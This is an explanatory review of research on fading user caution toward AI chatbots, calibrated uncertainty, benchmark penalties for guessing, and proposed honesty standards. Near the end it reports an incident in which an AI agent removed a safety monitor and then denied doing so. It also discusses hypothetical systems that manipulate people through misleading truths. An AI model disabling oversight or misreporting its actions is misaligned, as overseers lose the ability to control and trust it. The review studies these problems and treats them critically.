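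Many participants separated usefulness from accuracy. They followed the chatbot's suggestions when little was at stake, such as when cooking, but were reluctant to rely on it for facts because it gave no sources. Several said they would stop using it after the study because they didn't trust it. Departures like these would add to the selection effect in surveys of chatbot users. However, the researchers recruited participants through their own networks, and being asked repeatedly about trust may have made people more critical.

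### Looking for faults and trusting more

In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 Americans to look for problematic, questionable or unfair responses from a chatbot and to flag any they found. Over 551 conversations, participants often failed to find the problems they expected. On average, they considered the chatbot more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found problems.

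People who found nothing can reasonably become more confident, but how much more should depend on how good the test was. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot is seriously biased. If an amateur's questions would expose such a bias only 10% of the time, finding nothing should raise the user's confidence that the chatbot is unbiased from 50% to 53%. If an expert's test would expose it 80% of the time, finding nothing should raise that confidence to 83%.

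The participants' tests were probably closer to the amateur's. According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, they tended to look for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts, and could miss subtler biases. Many treated a few trick questions as an audit, but a chatbot's refusal to explain how to build a bomb is little evidence of whether it treats job applicants fairly.

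Greater trust is harder to justify among people who did find faults. They may have expected worse, in which case finding only a few minor problems could be a reason to trust the chatbot more. Tolsdorf and colleagues think participants relied on surface cues, particularly how well the chatbot performed and how useful it was. While looking for bias, people also saw quick, polished answers, which may have impressed them more than the faults put them off. Participants who trusted the chatbot more to begin with also flagged fewer problems, so they were less likely to correct any excess trust.

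### Who checks the answers

Users can get their own feedback on an assistant's accuracy by checking its answers against another source. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) observed how often they do. Their 199 participants answered six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot gave each person right answers to three questions and wrong answers to the other three. Participants could check the answers through a web search button or any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

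Most participants either always checked the chatbot's answers, by opening at least one page that wasn't an AI tool, or never did. Eighty-two checked on all six questions, 63 on none, and 54 on some. They checked somewhat more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but they were no more likely to check when its answer was wrong than when it was right.

People who trusted chatbots more checked much less. This fits the idea that growing trust reduces checking, but participants reported their trust only at the end, so some may have lost trust because their checks had exposed errors. Checking on non-AI pages did not decline from the first question to the sixth. Complacency like that seen after about 20 minutes in the flight simulator may take longer to develop, or may require a task that leaves people with less spare attention. Participants also knew that the extension was recording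 them, which could have made them more diligent than usual.

Half of the participants used a chatbot with a warm style, which began its answers with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer, but had no significant effect on whether they checked. If 40% would have agreed with the neutral chatbot, about 58% would have agreed with the warm one. Jones and colleagues similarly found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, although they did not vary it experimentally.

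The number of non-AI pages that people visited when checking was unrelated to whether they answered correctly, while consulting another AI tool was associated with more correct answers. This may be because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict or are easy to misread. An ordinary web search would probably work better for simpler facts.

In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) questions whether checking depends on trust. In a survey of 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily, 67% agreed that they double-check information from a chatbot before acting on it, but only 16% said they don't generally trust its answers. The correlation between trust and checking was 0.01. Pyae argues that frequent users check out of routine, not because they expect to find many mistakes.

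If that is right, users could lose their wariness and still notice errors, because the noticed share *d* would depend on habit rather than doubt. Yazan and colleagues' results partly support this, since so many people checked every time. But they also found a strong link between trust and checking, and they recorded what people did, while Pyae asked one question about what people say they do. Pyae's sample was mostly students, many in computing and engineering, who may have learned to check in their courses. When Pyae excluded five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation changed to −0.12. This is still not significant, but the change shows that a correlation near zero is weak evidence of no link in a survey of this size.

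Citations make an answer easier to check, but they can also increase trust among people who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers included citations, though they trusted answers with random citations less than those with accurate ones. People who inspected the citations tended to trust the answers less than people who didn't. Some may have found problems, while others may have looked because they were already doubtful.

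### How often daily use provides feedback

In these experiments, people's reliance on an assistant followed its reliability most closely when they learned promptly and with certainty whether each answer was right. Some everyday uses of AI provide this kind of feedback. A programmer can see within seconds that code doesn't run, and one of the Snapchat users could taste that the chatbot's carbonara recipe was good. But code can pass a quick test and still contain a security flaw.

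In many other uses, feedback is late, ambiguous or missing. As Jones and colleagues point out, someone who follows an assistant's financial or dietary advice may wait years for the result, and a job application can fail for reasons unrelated to the advice behind it. Someone who asks about history may never get any feedback.

Surveys and usage data cited in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) suggest that up to 20% of people who use language models regularly ask them for personal advice. Participants in that study readily followed a chatbot's advice about their own problems, but in the long term they were no better off than a control group. An individual can't make this comparison, because they never find out how they would have felt without the advice, so they may credit the chatbot if their week goes well.

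Users' own knowledge can only partly make up for poor feedback, because they mostly ask about things they don't know and can be wrong about things they think they know. Jones and colleagues' participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong, although the questions were unusually misleading.

Good feedback on one question can also make people too trusting on the next. In Experiment 1, an advisor that had been right four times in a row persuaded 96% of participants of a false answer in the fifth conversation. Trusting it was reasonable given its record, but participants couldn't know from four correct answers to other questions whether it was right about this one. A programmer who has watched an assistant write working code for a year is in a similar position when they first ask it about a medicine.

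## Whether fading caution calls for stricter honesty standards

If the assistant is wrong about the medicine, nobody may notice until the programmer has taken it. Cases like this suggest an argument for holding assistants to stricter standards of honesty:

1. Users' doubt now catches some of an assistant's errors before anyone acts on them.
2. That doubt may weaken faster than the errors decline.
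3. Users often can't see the errors that remain.
4. So a standard that counts on users' doubt will come to protect them less.

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues made part of this argument before ChatGPT existed. They thought the false statements of GPT-3, an early language model, did little harm, partly because it made so many that most people knew not to trust it.

Companies rely on users to doubt what chatbots tell them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, collected the notices that came with popular chatbots. Google's Gemini, for example, told users to double-check its responses, which protects only the users who do so.

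### How a better assistant can leave more false beliefs

Let *d* now be the share of errors that users notice before anyone acts on them, which is smaller than the share they ever find out about. Out of 1,000 answers, users then accept

1,000(1 − *r*)(1 − *d*)

false ones. The values of *r* and *d* in this table are illustrative, not measurements.

| Assistant and users | *r* | *d* | False answers | Noticed in time | Accepted |
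|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant, wary users | 0.90 | 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Better assistant, equally wary users | 0.95 | 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Better assistant, trusting users | 0.95 | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Slightly better again, trusting users | 0.956 | 0.1 | 44 | 4 | 40 |
| Very good assistant, nobody checks | 0.99 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If users stayed equally wary, halving the assistant's errors would halve their false beliefs, from 40 to 20. If they stop noticing most errors, they end up with 45 false beliefs, even though the assistant makes half as many errors. To get back to 40, the developer would have to cut the error rate further, to about 4.4%.

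These numbers favour the argument because users start out catching more than half of the errors. If they caught only 10% at first, losing all their caution would raise the number they accept by about 11%, and almost any improvement in the assistant would outweigh that. Even users who catch 60% at first and then stop checking altogether will accept fewer false answers than before if the error rate falls below 4%.

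Checking less may also be worthwhile even if users end up with a few more false beliefs. Suppose 10 in 1,000 answers are wrong, a check exposes nine errors in ten, and users check answers at random. They need about 670 checks per 1,000 answers to notice 60% of the errors, but only about 110 to notice 10%. Checking less therefore saves them about 560 checks, and they accept five more false answers. That is clearly worthwhile for film trivia but far too dangerous for drug doses.

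Heavier use can also increase the number of accepted errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, the agency approves 50% more harmful ones than before. Similarly, users who ask an assistant three times as many questions can accept more wrong answers even if its error rate halves, though they also get many more correct ones.

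The reliability figures are at least realistic for some work. In *The Checking Problem* (2026), four models got between 93% and 97% of a set of business tasks right. But the model at 93% overall scored only 32% on reconciling financial statements, so users may need to be far more sceptical on some tasks than a good average suggests.

### How well the premises hold up

Users question many of the answers chatbots give them. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, taken from publicly shared or donated conversations. In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

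This doesn't show how many errors they caught. People also dispute correct answers, and the records don't show whether they looked anything up elsewhere. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" is only asking the same source again. A language model sorted the messages, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checks and challenges it identified, but nobody measured how many it missed. The 60% figure is therefore a guess, though it is safe to say that doubt catches some errors.

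The evidence that doubt can fade quickly is stronger than the evidence that it fades faster than errors do. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as writing code. They were more likely to catch a hidden defect right after a visible failure, but this advantage shrank if the agent did something correctly in between. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors, and cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate. In the 1992 flight simulation, however, people missed rare and common failures about equally often.

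People may also keep checking AI's answers after they stop doubting them. In the survey *Alignment Debt* (2025), 91.5% of people who had trouble with the reliability of AI's answers said they check them against other sources, as did 80.8% of the other respondents. People probably overstate how often they check, but if the gap between the two groups is roughly right, most checking doesn't depend on having had such trouble.

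The available trends also don't show doubt falling faster than errors. The share of Americans who lack confidence in information from AI fell by about a quarter between 2024 and 2026, and the share of answers with significant problems fell by about as much between the BBC's two audits. These figures come from different countries and neither measures *d*, so the second premise remains possible but unconfirmed.

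The claim that users often can't see the remaining errors has the strongest support. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, false arguments persuaded people who were unsure of an answer almost as often as true ones did. Wachter and colleagues think subtle mistakes that only an expert would notice are more dangerous than obvious inventions. One of their examples is ChatGPT's claim that companies need explicit consent to process personal data under European law. Most people would find this plausible, but consent is only one of several legal grounds.

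However, accepting a false answer doesn't always leave someone worse informed. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Yet they were no less accurate on the questions the model got wrong than people without its help, presumably because many would have made a mistake anyway. The formula therefore overstates how many false beliefs an assistant adds.

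### When a hearer may accept an answer without checking

Someone who stops checking isn't necessarily doing anything wrong. People learn most of what they know from others, and Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that David Hume thought no kind of reasoning was "more common, more useful" than reasoning from other people's reports. Philosophers disagree about when a hearer is entitled to believe such reports.

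On views that go back to Hume, hearers need positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable, and these reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Thomas Reid held instead that hearers may believe what people say unless they have a reason to doubt it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Elizabeth Fricker's view is stricter than Reid's and closer to Hume's. She thinks adults need reasons to trust the particular speaker on the particular occasion, and that knowing testimony is usually true isn't enough, because people are much more reliable on some subjects than on others.

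The programmer has watched the assistant's code run, and so has the kind of reasons Hume wanted for trusting it. On Fricker's view, these reasons don't justify trusting what the assistant says about medicines. Someone who has read a thousand of the assistant's answers about history without checking any has hardly any evidence that its testimony is reliable.

Reid would be more lenient, but he based the right to believe on two natural dispositions that God gave humans, one to tell the truth and one to believe what others say. An assistant's makers may have trained it partly to give answers that people like. Critics of Reid's view also use a thought experiment in which aliens drop a notebook that seems to say, in English, that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt this, but believing it would be rash. A person trying an unfamiliar chatbot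 is in a better position only because other people have tested chatbots.

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) compare conversation to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide with them, but they also watch where others are going, mostly without thinking about it, and pay more attention when someone behaves oddly. In the same way, a hearer can believe most of what people say without checking it, while staying alert to signs of error or dishonesty.

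This works less well with assistants. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that people are still vigilant when they read an AI's answer, but that fluency and confidence no longer indicate a trustworthy speaker. A nervous student who invents a date may hesitate, while a chatbot can produce a wrong date as smoothly as a right one.

Pedestrians also take care because others are watching them. If users rarely notice errors, a company has less commercial reason to fix them. Evans and colleagues similarly argue that customers in a market can't pay to avoid falsehoods they don't detect.

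Some philosophers divide the responsibility between speaker and hearer. On one such view, a hearer needs only modest reasons to believe a speaker, provided the speaker really is reliable. This seems the most sensible view of assistants. It allows people to accept an answer unchecked when competent testers have found the assistant reliable on that kind of question and a mistake would do little harm. It also requires the assistant's makers to make it reliable. A strict follower of Hume might object that a tester's certificate is just more testimony, but few people could learn much about medicine without relying on testimony of this kind.

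### What a standard could demand

A standard of honesty could demand several different things, and they don't all help a user who has stopped checking.

| Demand | How it reduces false beliefs | Does it help someone who never checks? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | There are fewer false answers | Yes |
| No deception | The assistant doesn't mislead on purpose | Not against honest mistakes |
| Stated uncertainty | Users learn which answers to doubt | Only if they take notice of it |
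| Admission of ignorance | The user gets no answer instead of a bad guess | Yes |
| Correction of past errors | Users hear about mistakes they missed | Yes, if the correction comes in time |

As users become less cautious, it becomes more urgent for a system to be accurate and admit what it doesn't know, because these protect users without any effort on their part. The case for correcting past errors also grows stronger. A wary user might discover a mistake alone, but a trusting one will probably learn of it only if the company contacts them, as carmakers do in a recall. The company would then need to know who received the wrong answer, which could conflict with users' privacy. Deception is objectionable however wary people are, though it can do more damage to those who have stopped looking for it.

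Users can catch many more errors with a small amount of checking when an assistant states how confident it is in each answer. *The Checking Problem* describes how reviewers inspect the answers with the lowest stated confidence first, and have "nothing to triage on" if a tool gives no confidence levels. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and marks 100 as uncertain, including 40 of the wrong ones. A user who checks only the marked answers and catches 90% of the errors among them accepts 14 wrong answers. If the same user checked 100 answers at random, they would accept about 45 wrong answers.

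Marks of uncertainty help only if people respond to them. Biswas and Lin found that users were more likely to check or dispute an answer if it expressed uncertainty, but they could not show that the uncertainty was the reason. Such answers may be about harder questions.

Sincerity alone does much less to prevent false beliefs. Evans and colleagues call an AI system honest if it asserts only what it believes, and truthful if what it asserts is true, so an honest system is truthful only if its beliefs are true. If an assistant sincerely gives 100 false answers in 1,000 and nobody checks them, users end up with as many false beliefs as if those answers had been lies, although lies might be about more damaging things.

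Requiring only sincerity could backfire. If developers reward a system both for being sincere and for saying something false, it may learn to believe the falsehood. Large systems could also avoid blame as companies sometimes do, when a spokesperson sincerely repeats something that colleagues know is untrue.

### Negligent falsehoods and later proposals

Evans and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such. The test doesn't depend on what the system believed or intended, or on proof of harm. For example, if a company withdraws a drug in the morning, an assistant without access to that day's news isn't negligent for recommending it that afternoon, but one that could have searched the web may be.

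Certifiers could test systems before release, and adjudicators could judge disputed statements afterwards. The standard for negligence would depend on the subject and on what current AI can do, so it would become stricter as AI improved. The public's fading caution is another reason to raise the standard over time.

Stricter standards may themselves make people less cautious. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that people who trust AI more will base bigger decisions on its answers, so the remaining falsehoods could do great harm. They still expect total harm to fall, and they recommend extra precautions when the stakes are high. Under the formula, the number of accepted falsehoods falls only if the standard cuts the error rate by a larger factor than it raises the share of errors that users miss.

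One proposed safeguard is for users who suspect an assistant of misleading them to ask it follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would change their minds. This fits badly with fading caution because it would help only people who are suspicious enough to ask.

*Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing AI safety, argues that a standard covering only explicit claims could do more harm than good. An AI system with an incentive to manipulate people could use misleading truths, stories or insinuations instead, and users would trust it more because it met the standard. Similarly, a strong chess program that is forbidden to give checkmate with its queen will still beat weak players. The argument is less persuasive for assistants whose false claims are honest mistakes, since they have no reason to look for another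 way to mislead.

But even honest mistakes could become harder to notice. In the reply's example, fines depend on how clearly false a statement is. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to say that the United States has three billion people or that it has 370 million. The obvious error carries four times the fine but does no more harm on average, because fewer people believe it. If the developer can halve the rate of either error only by doubling the rate of the other, it will pay less in fines by halving the obvious one. Total harm then rises by 25%, and trusting users encounter more of the errors they are least likely to catch.

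Wachter and colleagues want a legal duty that covers what they call careless speech, which includes false statements but also answers that leave out vital context, rely on one school of thought or fail to signal uncertainty. This duty would cover some statements that are true but misleading. It would also be less precise, and they accept that people could reasonably disagree about whether an answer is careless. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, emphasise what would justify trust. They want AI systems to demonstrate their competence and make claims that others can test, which would give users something closer to the reasons Hume asked for.

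### Objections to stricter standards

Adults are arguably responsible for checking what they read, which is fair when checking is easy and the assistant has clearly said that it is unsure. But checking often takes knowledge that the user lacks, which may be why they asked. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI learning materials in a university course, calls separating good output from bad a "judgement burden" and argues that it is heaviest for weaker students. If students must do this themselves, AI widens the gap between strong and weak, but if experts check the materials first, the weaker students gain most. It is also wasteful for a million users to look for an error that the developer could fix once.

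Strict standards could also lead to refusals and empty hedging. Evans and colleagues point out that an assistant can avoid all falsehoods by saying nothing. They expect irritated customers to discourage needless caveats, but customers could also use software that removes the caveats, or learn to ignore them. If the assistant in the earlier example marked all 1,000 answers as uncertain, the marks would be useless. Hedging can even mislead. If a very knowledgeable assistant says it has no idea, people may wrongly conclude that the question is still open. This objection holds against any standard that counts only falsehoods. A better standard would also count unnecessary refusals and test whether the answers marked as uncertain are wrong more often.

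Other sources disclaim accuracy without causing much outrage. Wikipedia, for instance, doesn't guarantee the validity of its articles. However, its readers can see an article's references and history, and one person's correction fixes the article for everyone, whereas a chatbot's answer usually has a single reader. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of answers appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address, though the records may have lost some links. Still, the objection is right that a source shouldn't face a stricter standard merely because it is AI. Printed encyclopedias kept some errors for decades, and the argument from fading caution would have applied to them too.

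Distrust also has drawbacks. In the complementarity experiment, seeing the model's output raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, a benefit they would have lost by ignoring it. Suppose the wary users in the first row of the table catch 60 false answers but also reject 10% of the 900 true ones. They would lose 90 correct answers to avoid 60 wrong ones. This is a good reason not to solve the problem by frightening users. The same objection doesn't apply to making assistants more accurate, which lets people accept good advice at less risk.

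The most serious worry is that some body has to decide what is true, and governments or companies could use it for censorship and propaganda. Evans and colleagues themselves mention the Ministry of Truth in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They suggest letting AI express almost any opinion with suitable caveats, revising judgements as evidence changes, and having several evaluators or a decentralised system like Wikipedia's. In an online discussion of *Truthful AI*, one participant suggests making standards voluntary and letting people choose among competing evaluators. Another fears that each political camp would then have its own censors.

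*Truthfulness standards and credibility* is more pessimistic and expects the powerful to take control of any such body by default. It also doubts that a company would defend a true claim that 95% of people find horrible. Wachter and colleagues propose open, democratic processes and, according to the University of Oxford (2024), "public governance of truth", but democratic control may not help much if companies give in to majority opinion. These safeguards reduce the danger without removing it, so the objection still applies to giving any single body the power to rule on contested questions. It applies much less to requiring assistants to express uncertainty where they are often wrong, because evaluators can test that on questions with undisputed answers, such as the boiling point of lead.

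## Honesty standards in use and how to test them

Developers already ask their assistants to express uncertainty and to do much else that an honesty standard could require. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the values and conduct the company wants from its assistant, Claude, and OpenAI's Model Spec does the same for the models behind ChatGPT. The table compares the constitution with the detailed rules that OpenAI (2025) published in October.

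| Subject | Anthropic, January 2026 | OpenAI, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Claude should basically never lie, even to be kind | No lies by default, even to be kind, but explicit instructions can override this |
| Misleading by omission | No false impressions through selective emphasis; a weaker duty to volunteer useful information | No deliberate withholding of facts that would materially change what the user believes |
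| Uncertainty | Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has | Express doubt whenever it would or should affect what the user does |
| Admitting error | Claude should be honest about what it did and any mistakes it made | Be open about actions and their side effects; after breaking a higher-ranking instruction, stop and alert a person |

OpenAI replaced its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, so individual rules may have changed. Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version says a model should be truthful about its knowledge, its actions and how sure it is.

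The two companies differ most over lies told on a business's behalf. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want its customers to know. If a customer asks, the model may answer that it isn't sure. Anthropic lets businesses rename Claude and keep the underlying model secret, but Claude should not deny being Claude. A lie about a model's name takes away evidence about its reliability, even though it won't give anyone a false belief about medicine. A customer who has learned that a particular model is unreliable can't apply that knowledge to Fred.

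OpenAI also considered it better for the model to lie than to reveal information explicitly marked as confidential, and better still to refuse. It expected such cases to be extremely rare and to come mostly from people trying to trick the model.

Neither company makes its standard stricter as users check less, though Anthropic comes closer. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes a passage in which Anthropic argues that honesty matters even more for Claude than for a person, because people will need to trust what AI tells them as it becomes more capable and influential. The constitution also accepts well-placed trust, though not under that name. It says people can reasonably rely on sources they can't check, such as a doctor or an encyclopedia, provided the source is reliable and their trust responds to that reliability.

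Under OpenAI's rule on uncertainty, whether a model should express doubt depends on how much harm relying on a wrong answer could cause, not on how likely the user is to rely on it. The rule's words "or should" mean that the model should warn even a user who will probably ignore the warning.

Microsoft AI has a comparable text, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft meant to guide models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft bars models from hiding their reasoning. That could help investigators find out why a model gave a wrong answer, but few people asking about a train time will read the reasoning behind the answer.

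### What European law adds

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses overreliance directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest. The article usually does not cover someone at home asking a general chatbot about a medicine.

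Article 50 covers ordinary chatbots from 2 August 2026. Developers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The rule protects people from mistaking a machine for a person, but it does little about wrong answers and might increase reliance on them. Logg and colleagues found that people followed the same estimate more closely when they were told it came from an algorithm.

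### Measuring calibrated confidence

Testing whether an assistant is honest about its uncertainty requires a comparison between how sure it sounds and how often it is right. An assistant's confidence is calibrated if, of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

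*N* is the number of answers, *pᵢ* is the confidence in answer *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 80% confidence adds 0.04 to the sum if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

The next table compares three imaginary assistants that each get 800 of 1,000 answers right. The last column gives the expected calibration error. To calculate it, an evaluator groups answers by stated confidence, finds the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the differences, giving larger groups more weight.

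| Assistant | Stated confidence | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% on every answer | 0.196 | 0.19 |
| B | 80% on every answer | 0.160 | 0 |
| C | 95% on 700 answers (665 right), 45% on 300 answers (135 right) | 0.108 | 0 |

Assistant B is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help users decide which answers to check. A user who checks only assistant C's 300 doubtful answers will cover 165 of its 200 errors, whereas checking 300 answers at random would cover about 60. A standard that required only a low calibration error would rate B and C as equally good, so evaluators should also report the Brier score or a similar measure.

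OpenAI told its models to express uncertainty with phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure", and to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. These phrases are more natural to read but harder to score, because an evaluator has to decide what probability "I think" stands for, and a user may have a different probability in mind.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the tests that developers use encourage assistants to state falsehoods confidently. They begin with a model's initial training, in which it learns to predict text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage.

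Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. But most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under those rules, even a random guess at a birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. A developer who wants to top the rankings therefore has a reason to train a model to guess.

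Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model is right with probability *p*, its expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p* − *t*, so answering pays only if *p* is greater than *t*.

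| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 30% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary test) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

OpenAI published an example alongside the paper, using SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Ranking by accuracy alone puts the older model first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With *t* at 0.5, the older model scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4. Even a penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the order.

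The penalty works only if the model's confidence is roughly right. If a model assigns 95% confidence to answers that are right only 60% of the time, then with *t* at 0.9 it will keep answering and lose three points per question on average. The scores will reveal the overconfidence, but users aren't protected unless the developer fixes it. The right threshold also depends on the stakes, since 75% may be enough for film trivia but is far too low for a drug dose.

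OpenAI's ranking of outcomes was finer than the one in these tests. From best to worst, the outcomes were a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Assigning points to these outcomes determines when the model should answer. Suppose they are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −3 points. The model should then abstain if it is less than about 56% sure, hedge between 56% and 91%, and answer plainly above that. A developer could respond to users who no longer check its answers by increasing the penalty for confident wrong answers, which would raise the upper threshold.

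In this ranking, OpenAI counted it as a violation if a model gave a confident wrong solution to a hard mathematics problem or simply replied that the question was too hard. If the model tried two approaches and admitted that both had failed, OpenAI counted that as only a minor fault.

### How recent models perform

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, adopted a penalty of this kind in AA-Omniscience (2025), a test of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, so *t* is 0.5, and scores run from −100 to 100. When the test came out that November, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. An assistant that refused every question would have scored zero and beaten nearly all of them, which shows how often they guessed. It also shows why a score like this can't be the only measure of a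 useful assistant.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead soon afterwards with 13 points, by knowing more rather than by guessing less. It answered about 53% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on 88% of the rest. With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would have scored about −70. These questions are much harder than most of what people ask, and companies have since released newer models, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a current assistant misleads an ordinary user.

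OpenAI has tested how well its models comply with the Model Spec and reports improvements in areas including honesty and transparency. The overall compliance rate for the later GPT-5 models was in the mid-to-high 80s. OpenAI expected some increase because the Spec had changed since it trained the older models, but it attributes part of the gain to real improvement. The overall score also covers matters such as handling sensitive situations, so it doesn't measure honesty alone.

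A model that is accurate about the world can still be dishonest about itself. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A test of factual questions would not have caught this. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* likewise warns that Claude may fall short of the company's intentions, and it promises openness about this, for example in its models' system cards.

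The rule against flattery is easier to test. OpenAI required the factual part of an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question. An evaluator can ask whether a medicine is safe, once as someone who hopes it is and once as someone who doubts it, and check whether the facts in the two answers match.

### Whether users respond to stated uncertainty

A calibrated assistant does its users little good if they misread how sure it is. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from GPT-4o and two earlier models, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people's estimates did. Longer explanations made people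 more confident, although the answers were no more accurate.

When the researchers changed the wording to match the models' internal confidence, so that a doubtful answer began with a phrase like "I am not sure", both problems shrank. The models had useful information about their own reliability, but their usual wording didn't reflect it. This is encouraging because a developer can change an assistant's wording more easily than remove its errors. However, participants only judged the answers and didn't have to act on them.

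An earlier experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), did examine reliance. In it, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly, though they still followed some wrong answers. An impersonal phrase, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

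A later experiment, reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), was less encouraging. It gave 400 people logic questions and asked them to estimate quantities in pictures. Participants answered alone, saw advice from a language model, and answered again. Some of the advice came with a disclaimer, some had its uncertain parts highlighted, and some left readers to work out the final answer. These measures reduced overreliance but generally did not make people better at choosing between good and bad advice. It is easy to make people warier of all advice, but they then reject correct answers too.

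### General disclaimers and specific warnings

How many right answers people reject because of a warning depends on which answers carry it. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and a warning makes people 15 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer and 10 points less likely to accept a right one. If every answer carries the warning, people accept 7.5 fewer wrong answers but reject 95 more right ones. If only 100 answers carry it, including 40 of the wrong ones, people accept six fewer wrong answers and reject only six more right ones.

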